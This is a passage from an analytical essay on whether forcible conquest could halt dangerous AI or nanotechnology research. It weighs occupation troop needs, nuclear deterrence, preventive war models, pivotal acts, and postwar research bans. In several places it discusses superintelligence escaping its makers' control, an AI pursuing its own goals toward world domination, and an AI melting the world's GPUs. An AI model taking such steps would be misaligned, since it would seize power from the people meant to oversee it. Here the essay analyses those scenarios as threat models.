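The main dispute is about the soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war with 100 such bombs and found that most of the soot stayed too low to affect the climate for long. Alan Robock, who also worked on the famine study, replied with colleagues that the simulation used an area with too little to burn and ended too early. The famine figures also depend on Xia and colleagues' assumption that countries would stop trading food, which would be disastrous for those that import most of it.

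A newer assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), leaves the matter unsettled. The committee found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how societies would respond, and noted that errors compound from one step to the next. For instance, the amount of soot in the upper atmosphere depends on how much material burns, how much of that becomes soot and how much of the soot rises high enough. If each of these could be half or double the best guess, the highest estimate would be 64 times the lowest. The assessment excluded radioactive fallout. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies want researchers to spend less time on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

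Someone who thinks superintelligence will otherwise kill everyone might accept all these risks. But they would also need good reason to think the occupation would work.

### How many soldiers an occupation needs

The usual rule of thumb for the size of an occupying force comes from James Quinlivan, a RAND mathematician who compared past operations in a 1995 article for the US Army's journal *Parameters*. In the hardest cases, such as Malaya and Northern Ireland, the security forces numbered about 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, a conqueror would need about 28 million troops for China and 2.9 million for Russia. The US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty.

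Soldiers also need time at home. If each spent one year in three abroad, the conqueror would need 8.7 million soldiers to keep 2.9 million in Russia.

Occupations that met little resistance managed with far fewer soldiers. The Americans had roughly 5 soldiers per 1,000 people in Japan after its surrender, and the constabulary that later policed their zone of Germany had about 2.2 per 1,000.

| Troops per 1,000 people | Example | China | Russia | North Korea |
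|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Malaya, Northern Ireland | 28 million | 2.9 million | 520,000 |
| 5 | Japan after surrender | 7 million | 720,000 | 130,000 |
| 2.2 | US constabulary in Germany | 3.1 million | 320,000 | 57,000 |

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman doubts that any such rule is reliable. In a 2011 article in *Security Studies*, he examined 171 campaigns against insurgents since the First World War. Larger forces did somewhat better, but he found no threshold, at 20 per 1,000 or any other ratio, above which they could expect to win. So 28 million is a poor guide to how many soldiers occupying China would require, and an occupier with that many might still fail.

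A conqueror that only wanted to stop research might also leave most of the countryside alone. But many laboratories are in large cities, and soldiers guarding them would need food, fuel and safe roads. Even the lowest troop figure for China is more than twice the size of the entire American military.

In *Occupational Hazards*, a 2004 article in *International Security*, David Edelstein, another political scientist, counted 24 completed occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and judged that seven had achieved their aims, most of them after the Second World War. He thought occupations did best when the occupied people accepted that they needed one, when they and the occupier feared a common enemy, and when the occupier could convince them that it would leave.

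A conqueror enforcing a permanent halt would struggle to promise that it would leave. Fear of AI could take the place of a common enemy only if people in China or Russia were very afraid of it, and in that case their governments would probably have been easier to persuade in the first place. However, Edelstein set a higher standard than the conqueror needs to meet. He wanted the occupation to serve the occupier's interests after the troops had gone home, whereas a halt only requires that nobody does the forbidden research.

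### Ruling with fewer soldiers

An occupier would need far fewer troops if the country surrendered. In August 1945 Japan still had millions of men under arms, and most of them stopped fighting when the emperor told them to. The Americans then governed through Japanese officials. But Japan surrendered after years of defeats and two atomic bombs, and it had no atomic bombs of its own. A nuclear-armed government that surrendered would have to hand over the weapons that protected it.

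The conqueror could also rule through local collaborators. In the 1930s Britain ruled more than 300 million Indians with about 60,000 British soldiers, because Indians staffed most of the army, police and civil service. A collaborating government in Beijing could supply police who spoke Chinese and knew which laboratories to inspect.

Those policemen might not report everything they found. After the First World War, Allied inspectors spent years in Germany enforcing the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles. Meanwhile, German officers arranged, with their government's help, to test tanks and train military pilots in the Soviet Union. A collaborating government can collect taxes while protecting the programme that the conqueror came to stop. To detect this, the conqueror would need its own inspectors, or informers who trusted it to protect them.

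Automation could replace some of the troops. Cameras and drones can watch buildings, and current AI systems can read documents and messages far faster than people can. A much smaller garrison might be enough to deal with what they found. But people who resented the occupation would cut cables, shoot down drones and stop discussing their work near microphones, and the occupier would have to repair the equipment under fire. It would also depend heavily on AI to enforce a ban on AI research. Existing systems might be good enough at first, but the occupier would be under constant pressure to improve them.

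### Leaders with nothing left to lose

Even if most of a country's nuclear weapons were gone, its leaders might use the rest to avoid being occupied. Lieber and Press (2023), in *The Return of Nuclear Escalation*, describe how America's adversaries have adopted its Cold War strategy. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if it could not stop a Soviet invasion with conventional forces. Now it is mainly America's rivals that expect to lose a conventional war and have reason to threaten nuclear use.

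Countries have attacked nuclear powers without suffering nuclear retaliation. Ukraine seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held some of it for months. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments tried to keep the fighting conventional. These cases suggest that leaders do not use nuclear weapons as soon as foreign troops or missiles cross the border. But neither Ukraine nor India was trying to capture the enemy's capital or overthrow its government, so the cases are limited evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to an attempt to conquer it.

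Leaders facing conquest would have much less reason to hold back their nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the country's sovereignty or territorial integrity. An invasion meant to take over the country would plainly qualify. Leaders would also have personal reasons to fight on, since Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi were both killed by their enemies after losing power. A conqueror could offer them a comfortable exile, but they might not believe the offer.

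The leaders' subordinates might refuse an order to launch. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining factories, bridges and power stations, and his armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked with local officials to prevent much of it. They had weeks to stall, and destroying a country's industry takes thousands of people. A nuclear launch needs far fewer people and may take only minutes.

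The conqueror would also have to occupy more than one nuclear-armed country. If it had a 90 percent chance of occupying each one without a nuclear explosion, it would have about a 73 percent chance of doing so in three. If all eight other nuclear-armed countries resisted, the chance would fall to about 43 percent.

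## Conquest by whoever builds the technology first, and how rivals would react

An army with roughly today's weapons would have poor odds of disarming and occupying several nuclear powers, but one with assemblers or superintelligence might do much better. So in the strongest modern case for forcible suppression, a country or company builds the dangerous technology first, then uses it to stop everyone else with little loss.

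### Drexler's leading force

Drexler came close to this position in chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*. He expected the leading force to gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage" from assemblers. If it doubted it would win a later arms race, it would probably use its strength to keep its opponents from catching up. Active shields would then only have to stop attacks prepared in secret inside the protected territory, rather than attacks backed by the resources of half a continent. He also thought the lead could grow very quickly. If automated engineering ran a million times faster than human engineers, the leader could put the equivalent of a million years of work into designing its shields in a single year.

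One chapter later, he rejected conquest. The two chapters are mostly consistent because they describe different wars. The conqueror in chapter 12 fights nuclear powers to stop research everywhere, including its own. The leading force in chapter 11 already has the technology and keeps developing it, so nobody has to trust it to close its own laboratories, and work on the shields continues.

In chapter 12, Drexler wanted the democracies to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory, so that their opponents would see no advantage in attacking. That is in some tension with keeping those opponents from catching up, because the leading side would have to stop work on their territory. If Soviet engineers were about to finish an assembler in Siberia, the leading side could either let them finish it or interfere on Soviet territory.

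Drexler hoped to make this choice rarer by giving other countries less reason to build assemblers. The leader would hand out limited assemblers that could make houses or computers but not weapons, along with sealed miniature laboratories for research, and it would destroy the records of how it had built the first machines. He admitted that these were delaying tactics, because somebody seeking power would eventually succeed in building their own. The tactics would probably work better on companies than on governments, because a government that fears conquest wants weapons of its own, which the limited assemblers couldn't make.

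### Singletons and pivotal acts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these ideas their usual names. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he described a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for complete world domination. A singleton is a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI, and the term doesn't imply that a singleton would be good or bad.

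Bostrom thought that a project's chance of getting such an advantage depended on how its lead compared with the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past races for important military technologies, the leader was usually between a few months and a few years ahead. If the transition to far beyond human ability took a week, a project six months ahead would finish before anyone else had started. If it took ten years, several projects would be going through it together.

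A country with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. The United States did not conquer the world with its atomic monopoly, though it also lacked enough bombs and soldiers to do so. Bostrom suggested that caution, moral scruples and internal disagreement hold human governments back, and that an AI pursuing its own goals might have none of these.

More recent writers have made the definition stricter. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses one from forthcoming work by Coates, under which a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can get the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. The second condition matters for a permanent halt, because a country could defeat all its rivals and then lose its lead twenty years later.

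Before Eliezer Yudkowsky called for air strikes on rogue data centres in 2023, he had discussed a "pivotal act", something much smaller than world domination. It is a single action that prevents anyone else from later destroying the world with superintelligence. His usual example is an AI that builds tiny machines to melt the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI models. He offered this as a rough measure of how powerful the AI would have to be, and said it was not what he would do.

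Melting the chips would leave every government in control of its territory, so it would not be conquest. The plan is attractive because people would have to trust the AI with only one task, rather than with running the world. But an AI that could design those machines and get them into every data centre would already be extremely dangerous, so its makers would have to solve much of the control problem before they could use it. Manufacturers could also make more chips, so somebody would have to stop them or melt the new chips too.

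The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised the whole approach in a 2022 essay, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He thought that merely planning a pivotal act would do harm. A company that intends to destroy other people's hardware gives its competitors a reason to race and governments a reason to treat it as an enemy. Its staff would also find it harder to cooperate with outsiders on safety. Critch also thought that supporters dismissed the rest of the world too easily. A company with an AI that could shut down everybody's computers would have strong evidence that such AI was dangerous. It could show that evidence to governments, which could then impose controls openly and with some legitimacy.

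The obvious objection to Critch's alternative is that governments are slow. If competitors were days from building something uncontrollable, a demonstration to a parliamentary committee would not help much. With a year to spare, the alternative looks much better, because the company would not have to fight the governments whose help it needed. Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI now campaign for a treaty, partly because they do not think anyone knows how to build an AI that would carry out such a task safely.

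### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Military conquest would not work against Russia or China unless whoever built the technology first could avoid nuclear retaliation. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND (2025) list the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons" first among five national security problems that AGI might cause. One example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back. They argued that governments should prepare for this possibility, but did not predict it would happen.

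Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined the nuclear version in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Rodriguez, who interviewed them, summarises their account of how AI might help an attacker destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down any remaining missiles. Patell and Guest cite both the article and Coates for the view that a decisive advantage would require several demanding technical conditions to be met at the same time. The attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, though not to zero. Coates concludes that powerful AI alone would probably not be enough.

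In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains why an attacker would struggle to know whether a disarming strike would work. The strike would happen only once and involve thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse it on the real target. If it had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, all of them would work only about 37 percent of the time. An attacker could add backups, but would still have to estimate the reliability of the whole plan from simulations. An AI might write better simulations, but the attacker would have no good way to tell that they were better.

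A country that was behind in AI would have many fairly simple ways to protect itself. It could disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, scatter decoys, and choose its launchers' positions by tossing a coin in a private room. Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, out of reach of foreign navies. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a country could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. An attacker that disabled the country's command network would still have to destroy its weapons or overthrow its government before the network recovered.

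Fearon uses North Korea to show that wealth would not solve this problem. The United States has far more money, soldiers and warheads, and still cannot safely invade. An AI that doubled or tripled the American economy would not change that. He thinks a serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the two sides bid by accepting more risk of nuclear war, than a contest of strength. A government fighting for its survival will accept a very high risk.

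Edward Geist of RAND thinks it may be impossible for any computer to combine the data from all the sensors needed for a disarming strike. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he also expects AI to help the side that is hiding, by making deception easier.

These arguments are weaker if everything happens quickly, because moving submarines to a lake or rebuilding a command network takes time. Fearon accepts that AI could improve an attacker's chances while the defender's forces stayed the same. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But he makes a good point about people who assume AI could do anything physics permits. If they are right, he says, it makes little sense to race for the technology, because no safeguard would be strong enough to trust even one's own government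 with it. He says the only rational course would be to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. That reasoning hardly supports a halt in which the enforcer builds the technology first.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposing case. Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks disarming strikes have been impractical mainly because they cost too much. If AI did most of the design and engineering, a country with a large lead could afford several enormous projects at once by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites and lasers would search for submarines, and underwater drones would follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would intercept any missiles that survived the strike.

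The argument depends on how much costs would fall. Missile defence has been uneconomic because an interceptor costs more than the missile it stops. In Pimpale's illustration, each missile costs $1 million and each interceptor $10 million. AI then cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile's stays the same, which makes building more interceptors worthwhile. But that is a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the two cost the same.

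Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve by automating office work alone. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and production 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, production would also have to become about 70 to 80 percent cheaper. That may happen, since parts are often expensive for reasons other than their materials. A device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. But production also involves welding, testing and launching, which would not get cheaper as fast.

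Pimpale is probably right that a large lead in AI would make nuclear forces easier to attack. But the projects would take years, and other countries would see the interceptors being put in place. Delaney expects that even an early superintelligence would find it very hard to neutralise nuclear weapons before rivals noticed and intervened. A leader might have a real chance of winning eventually, but it would first have to get through a long period in which everyone could see its preparations.

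### Gubrud on assemblers

Assemblers might make that period much shorter. The physicist Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, considered assemblers in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a Foresight Institute conference. He complained that most writers on future weapons imagine that only one side has them, and asked what would happen if two roughly equal powers had them.

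He supposed that advanced assemblers could copy themselves in about 15 minutes. A country that started an hour late would be four doublings behind, with one machine for every sixteen on the other side. Each country would keep doubling until it began to run out of materials or energy, perhaps within hours. After that, the late starter would catch up if it had similar resources. So an hour's head start would give a country an enormous advantage that could vanish the same day. Its government would be under great pressure to attack at once, and the other government would know this and want to start first.

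The instability depends heavily on how fast the machines copy themselves. If each copy took a week, an hour's delay would leave a country less than half a percent behind, too small a gap to go to war over. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need special facilities, so the worst danger might come some time after the first assembler.

Gubrud saw a further danger once both sides had built their forces, because huge numbers of small weapons would share the oceans and nearby space, with enemies very close together. The side that gave the order first could attack everywhere at the same moment, while the other side's warnings could travel no faster than light. As the weapons multiplied, the gaps between them would shrink and striking first would become more valuable. He also thought submarines would no longer be able to hide once tiny sensors filled the sea.

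A country with a big enough lead could avoid all this by disarming everyone else, and Gubrud thought it might do so with few casualties. It could send machines the size of small insects into a rival's territory to quietly disable its weapons. Similarly, as the strategists in the Foresight Institute's fictional scenario study molecular manufacturing, they find more and more pre-emptive moves that the leading power could safely make.

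But Gubrud thought that anyone was unlikely to get such a lead. The cost of being early rises steeply, so a country that spent a fortune to be first would probably gain only a few years. Nuclear weapons would remain a strong deterrent until the new technology was very refined, and countries such as China and India could build tens of thousands more in about a decade with ordinary factories. He also doubted that democratic politicians would dare to attack. He expected several countries to get assemblers at about the same time. In that case, the leader in Drexler's chapter 11 would not have time to disarm anybody, but other countries' fear of being disarmed would be enough to start an arms race.

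### Why a rival might attack first

Drexler himself warned that if the democracies tried to develop the technology alone, their opponents might attack "while they still could". This would be a preventive war, which a country starts because it expects a rival to be more dangerous later.

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful bargain should leave both better off. The American political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that they can still fail to reach one because a country that is about to become much stronger cannot make a believable promise about how it will behave afterwards.

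For example, suppose two countries divide something worth 100 in each of two periods, and one of them, the leader, will have superintelligence by the second. If the rival attacks now, it has an 80 percent chance of winning everything in both periods, which is worth 160. It loses 20 by fighting, so attacking is worth 140.

If the rival waits, its chance of winning falls to 20 percent. A war in the second period would then be worth 20 minus, say, 10 in losses from the fighting, so the leader has no reason to give the rival more than 10 in that period. Even if the leader hands over the entire 100 in the first period to avoid war, the rival gets only 110 in total by waiting, which is less than it can expect from attacking at once.

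The leader can expect only 20 from the war, after its own losses of 20. Splitting the total of 200 so that the rival got 150 and the leader 50 would leave both better off than fighting would. But the rival can get no more than 100 in the first period, so the leader would have to promise it another 50 in the second. By then the leader would need to give only 10, and no court or army could make it keep its promise.

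The rival should wait if its losses from attacking now would exceed 60, even if waiting would leave it with nothing in the second period. This is one reason to think that nuclear weapons would restrain the country that was falling behind as well as the leader. War could also be avoided if the leader gave up its project, so that the balance of power never shifted, and the rival could be sure that it had.

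Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro made that problem central in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They pointed out that many shifts in power happen because a government chooses to build a new weapon. If a rival could see the project and was ready to attack it, that government would usually do better not to start. War becomes likely when the rival cannot tell whether the project exists.

Suppose the rival in the example above isn't sure that the project exists. If it doesn't, the rival keeps its 80 percent chance of winning, and waiting could be worth as much as 170. If it does, waiting is worth 110 at most. Attacking is worth 140 either way, halfway between the two, so the rival should attack as soon as it is more than 50 percent sure that the project exists. A government that attacked whenever it was 55 percent sure would be wrong 45 percent of the time, if its estimates were accurate. Debs and Monteiro's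 best-known example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that had already ended.

A leader can reduce this risk by letting its rivals see what it is doing, unless it intends to conquer them, in which case what they see would confirm their fears.

Researchers disagree about whether speed would increase or reduce the danger. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to building the technology, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks that racing itself leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government could go to war because it thinks its rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

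Real governments would be unsure of more than whether a project existed. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If a government in Beijing thought each of these was 50 percent likely, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the danger at 12.5 percent and might well decide that this did not justify war with a nuclear power. But if Washington adopted conquest as its policy, the last doubt would disappear and Beijing's estimate would double to 25 percent. A plan to suppress everyone else's research by force therefore makes rivals more likely to attack the planner before it can carry out the plan.

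### RAND's studies of attack and racing

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked how likely such wars are. RAND later published their study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They identified four things that would affect a government's decision:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power it expects;
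- how well the various preventive measures would work;
- what those measures would cost;
- whether it thinks a conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The last of these includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting. According to the study, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country to build AGI to keep its advantage. Clark notes that telling politicians how powerful AI may become could make them more careful but also more willing to attack.

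Burdette and Demelash looked at three scenarios and judged war unlikely. They thought a country was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting it. Attacking to keep a monopoly is roughly what Drexler's leading force would do. Their ranking seems plausible, since a country that already had AGI might expect to win with few losses, while one that attacked earlier would be risking a war over a technology nobody had yet seen in use. Of the writers Patell and Guest compare, Burdette and his colleagues think preventive war least likely, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think it most likely.

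The RAND study suggests spreading AI development across many well-protected data centres to make an attack less tempting. This would help a would-be conqueror as much as a country that only wanted to be left alone, because rivals would find it harder to stop the conqueror in time. Supporters of MAIM object to heavy protection for much the same reason.

In another RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine why countries race. They imagine two identical countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one is careful, its chance falls to x, less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents accidents, misuse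 or war.

If one country is careful, the other can raise its chance of being first by 0.5 − x by accelerating, so it expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both will accelerate. If c is larger, they are in a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe.

With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.2, the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80, or 24. A shared danger of more than 24 would then make cooperation stable. In the model, the loser still gets something from the winner's technology. If the loser expects the winner to conquer it, B could be more like −100, and the gain from accelerating rises to 60. Both countries might then race despite dangers that would otherwise have led them to slow down.

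Abraham and colleagues also model a race that continues over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems far away, because the ordinary benefits of steady progress count for more, so a government that wants a peaceful agreement would do well to get one early. If c is 10, the temptation in the first example is 14. With a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, neither country has reason to break away if careful development yields about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. At 50 percent, it has to yield 14 more.

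The model leaves out force and assumes that both governments see the same risks. It is useful here mainly because it shows that a threat of conquest affects the race long before any conquest happens. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

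### When conquest would be worth its risk

The arguments above can be combined into a simple rule. Let q be the chance of catastrophe from the technology if nobody attempts conquest, and q′ the chance if somebody does. Let r be the chance that the attempt causes a nuclear war, and h the harm from that war as a fraction of the harm from the catastrophe. The attempt reduces the expected harm from catastrophe by q − q′ and adds an expected harm of r × h from nuclear war, so it is worth the risk only if q − q′ > r × h.

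Suppose r is 30 percent, close to the earlier illustrative figure for occupying three nuclear-armed countries. If a nuclear war would be 30 percent as bad as the catastrophe (h), then r × h is 9 percent.

| | q | q′ | Reduction | r × h | Worth the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low danger, conquest works well | 5% | 1% | 4 points | 9% | No |
| High danger, conquest works fairly well | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 9% | Yes |
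| High danger, conquest barely helps | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 9% | No |

Two people who agree about everything in the military literature could still reach opposite conclusions about conquest if they estimate the technology's danger differently. Someone who puts the danger at 5 percent should reject conquest even if it would work perfectly, because it could remove at most 5 points of risk, which is less than r, the risk that conquest itself adds. If another person puts the danger at 80 percent and expects conquest to halve it, they should accept, because a reduction of 40 points would outweigh r even if r were twice as high.

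The value of h matters too. If the catastrophe is human extinction, and the lives of all future generations count, a nuclear war that left survivors might be only 1 percent as bad. Then r × h falls to 0.3 percent, and even the low-danger case passes. By this reasoning, a small reduction in the danger is enough to justify conquest, but there must be some reduction. The rule also leaves out deaths in the conventional fighting and the harm of living under the conqueror.

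For a leader that builds the technology first, q and q′ are closely connected. Suppose somebody thinks q is 80 percent because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. The leader's own superintelligence would presumably also be hard to control. If it had a 70 percent chance of escaping control, and a successful conquest still left a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, q′ would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.15, or about 75 percent, as in the last row of the table. q′ could be much lower than q only if the leader was far more careful than everyone else, which is difficult in a race, or if most of the danger came from deliberate misuse by other people.

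Conquest also has to be better than the best peaceful policy, and doing nothing is probably not the best one. If a treaty with inspections could reduce the danger from 80 percent to 45 percent without a war, conquest that reduced it to 40 percent would gain only 5 more points and lose 9.

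## Whether the conquering power would stop its own research

A power that conquered all its rivals could order their laboratories to close, but it would still have its own, probably the best in the world. Drexler's fourth premise is that it might keep these running, in which case the danger would remain in the conquering country.

### Reasons to stop and reasons to continue

The best reason to expect the conqueror to stop is that it would have nobody left to race. It could wait ten years for better safety research without losing any territory or influence.

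The conquering country would still have other reasons to continue its research after the war. Drexler expected any attempt at suppression to clash with the "vital interests of researchers, corporations, military establishments, and medical patients", and the conquering country would have all of these groups too. Having just won the war, its weapons companies and military officers would be well placed to defend the research behind their victory.

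Patients might be even harder to refuse. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, and believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. About 60 million people die every year. If AI research would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would mean 60 million more deaths. Supporters of the halt could answer that superintelligence might kill everybody, but people might find that forecast less persuasive than the illness of a relative.

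The conqueror would also have factions. If its army and secret police distrusted each other, each might start its own programme for fear that the other already had one, restarting the race inside a single country. The government also could not be certain that it had found every foreign laboratory, so its generals could always argue for a small secret project to learn what a hidden enemy might be able to do.

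These pressures probably wouldn't produce a race as fast as today's. A conqueror seems more likely to slow its research, put it under military control and describe it as defence. That would be a real improvement if most of the danger comes from haste, but the research would continue.

### The exemption problem

The conqueror's most respectable reason to continue its research would be to enforce the ban. To catch hidden AI projects, it would want AI that could read intercepted messages, detect odd patterns in electricity use and recognise a disguised training run, so it would exempt itself from its own ban. Drexler argued that AI systems could control other AI systems, much as institutions control other institutions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly expects present AI to be "among our best tools for defending against AI that's built carelessly".

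An exemption like this would be hard to keep small. Suppose the conqueror's police kept the AI they had on the day of victory and did no further research. A hidden group with a thousand chips could carry out about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year. If better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year, as in the earlier example about bombing, then after three years the same number of operations could produce a model that would take almost 10^27 operations today, close to the size of the largest projects. Researchers in hiding would surely improve their methods more slowly, but the police wouldn't know how much more slowly, so the cautious response would be to keep improving their own AI.

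The difficulty is worse with assemblers, because nobody could properly test an active shield against replicators without building some replicators. The conqueror would have to break its own ban or go without the defence.

For AI, the exemption could stay narrow for a while, because inspectors don't need very clever software as long as they can find hidden projects by counting chips and following shipments. The conqueror could also freeze the capabilities of its enforcement systems and publish exactly what they may do, but it would then have to resist every later request for an upgrade.

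Smallpox is a discouraging precedent. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, the known stocks of the virus ended up in two laboratories, one American and one Soviet. In 1996 the organisation's members agreed to destroy the stocks by 1999, but they repeatedly postponed the destruction, and both laboratories still had the virus decades later. The members delayed partly because somebody else might have a secret stock and scientists wanted live virus to develop smallpox drugs and vaccines.

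### What the Allies banned in Germany and Japan

After the Second World War, the victors did stop research in the countries they had defeated. On 29 April 1946 the American, British, French and Soviet commanders in Germany signed Law No. 25. The Control Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946) gives the law's purpose as prohibiting research for military purposes, controlling other work that might create a "war potential", and directing the rest along peaceful lines. The law dissolved all technical military organisations and banned Germans from applied research on nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rocket propulsion and gas turbine engines. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Applied Science Restricted In Germany* (1946) noted that the rules covered every university. Courts could sentence offenders to death in serious cases.

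The four powers did not apply these rules to themselves. Thirteen days before they signed the law, the US Army had launched a captured German V-2 rocket in New Mexico. It had brought over Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues to help with such work. That October, Soviet troops took more than 2,000 German specialists to the Soviet Union in a single operation. The Control Council ruled that past weapons work was not in itself a reason to dismiss or punish German researchers. It did require them to register with the occupation authorities, but a register of rocket engineers is as useful for hiring them as for stopping their research.

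In Japan the Americans went further. The occupation authorities banned all work on atomic energy, and in October 1945 the physicist Yoshio Nishina asked to use a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles, for biology and medicine. *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan* (Low, 2006) reports that the authorities agreed, referred the matter to Washington, and then withdrew their permission. On 24 November, army engineers began dismantling four cyclotrons in Tokyo, Kyoto and Osaka, although the physicist in charge at Kyoto protested that his had no military use. Soldiers had mistaken another machine for a cyclotron, so reports of a fifth were wrong.

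Low traces the order to the office of General Groves, who had run the American bomb project. Groves had asked for somebody to "secure" the cyclotrons, and one of his staff apparently took this to mean destroying them. According to a note to Acheson in *The Secretary of State to the Australian Minister (Eggleston)*, the State Department later told Australia that the War Department had not thought the order through and that Washington regretted it. The occupation then brought in two American physicists who could tell what the Japanese were working on. A conqueror that wants to halt research needs its own experts in that research, which is a mild form of the exemption problem.

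The ban continued despite the regret. The authorities registered people who knew about atomic energy and kept them under surveillance. U.S. State Department papers show that in December 1946 American officials were seeking an international policy to control even basic research and university teaching in nuclear physics in Japan. Four months earlier, President Truman had signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an act "for the development and control of atomic energy" at home. The University of California had a new cyclotron much larger than those in Japan. Ryōkichi Sagane, a physicist from the Tokyo institute that had lost two cyclotrons, later designed an instrument for experiments there.

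The Allies never promised to stop their own research, so they broke no promise by continuing it. They were also worried about each other. But the ban shows how easily victors treat research as a threat in a defeated country but as ordinary security at home. When the Western Allies returned most powers to a West German government in 1949, they reserved control over disarmament and "related fields of scientific research" (Federal Register, 1949).

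### The hydrogen bomb

The United States faced a more direct choice about its own research after the first Soviet atomic test. Some physicists wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In October 1949 the government's main scientific advisers on atomic energy met under J. Robert Oppenheimer. All eight who attended opposed the crash programme. Six thought the United States should never build the weapon and that refusing would set an example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to give up the bomb if other countries did the same. They thought anyone who cheated by testing one would be caught.

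On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. By most accounts the final meeting took about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb, was told that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952. Soviet physicists had started work on their own hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, so American restraint might not have stopped them.

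Truman asked what the Russians could do, and did not wait for evidence of what they were doing. If a conqueror asked its advisers whether anyone could be working on superintelligence in secret, they could rarely say no. A defender of conquest can fairly argue that Truman was deciding about a rival, and that an occupied Soviet Union would have given him nothing to fear, but a conqueror could still fear secret research after defeating its rivals.

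### Soviet germ weapons

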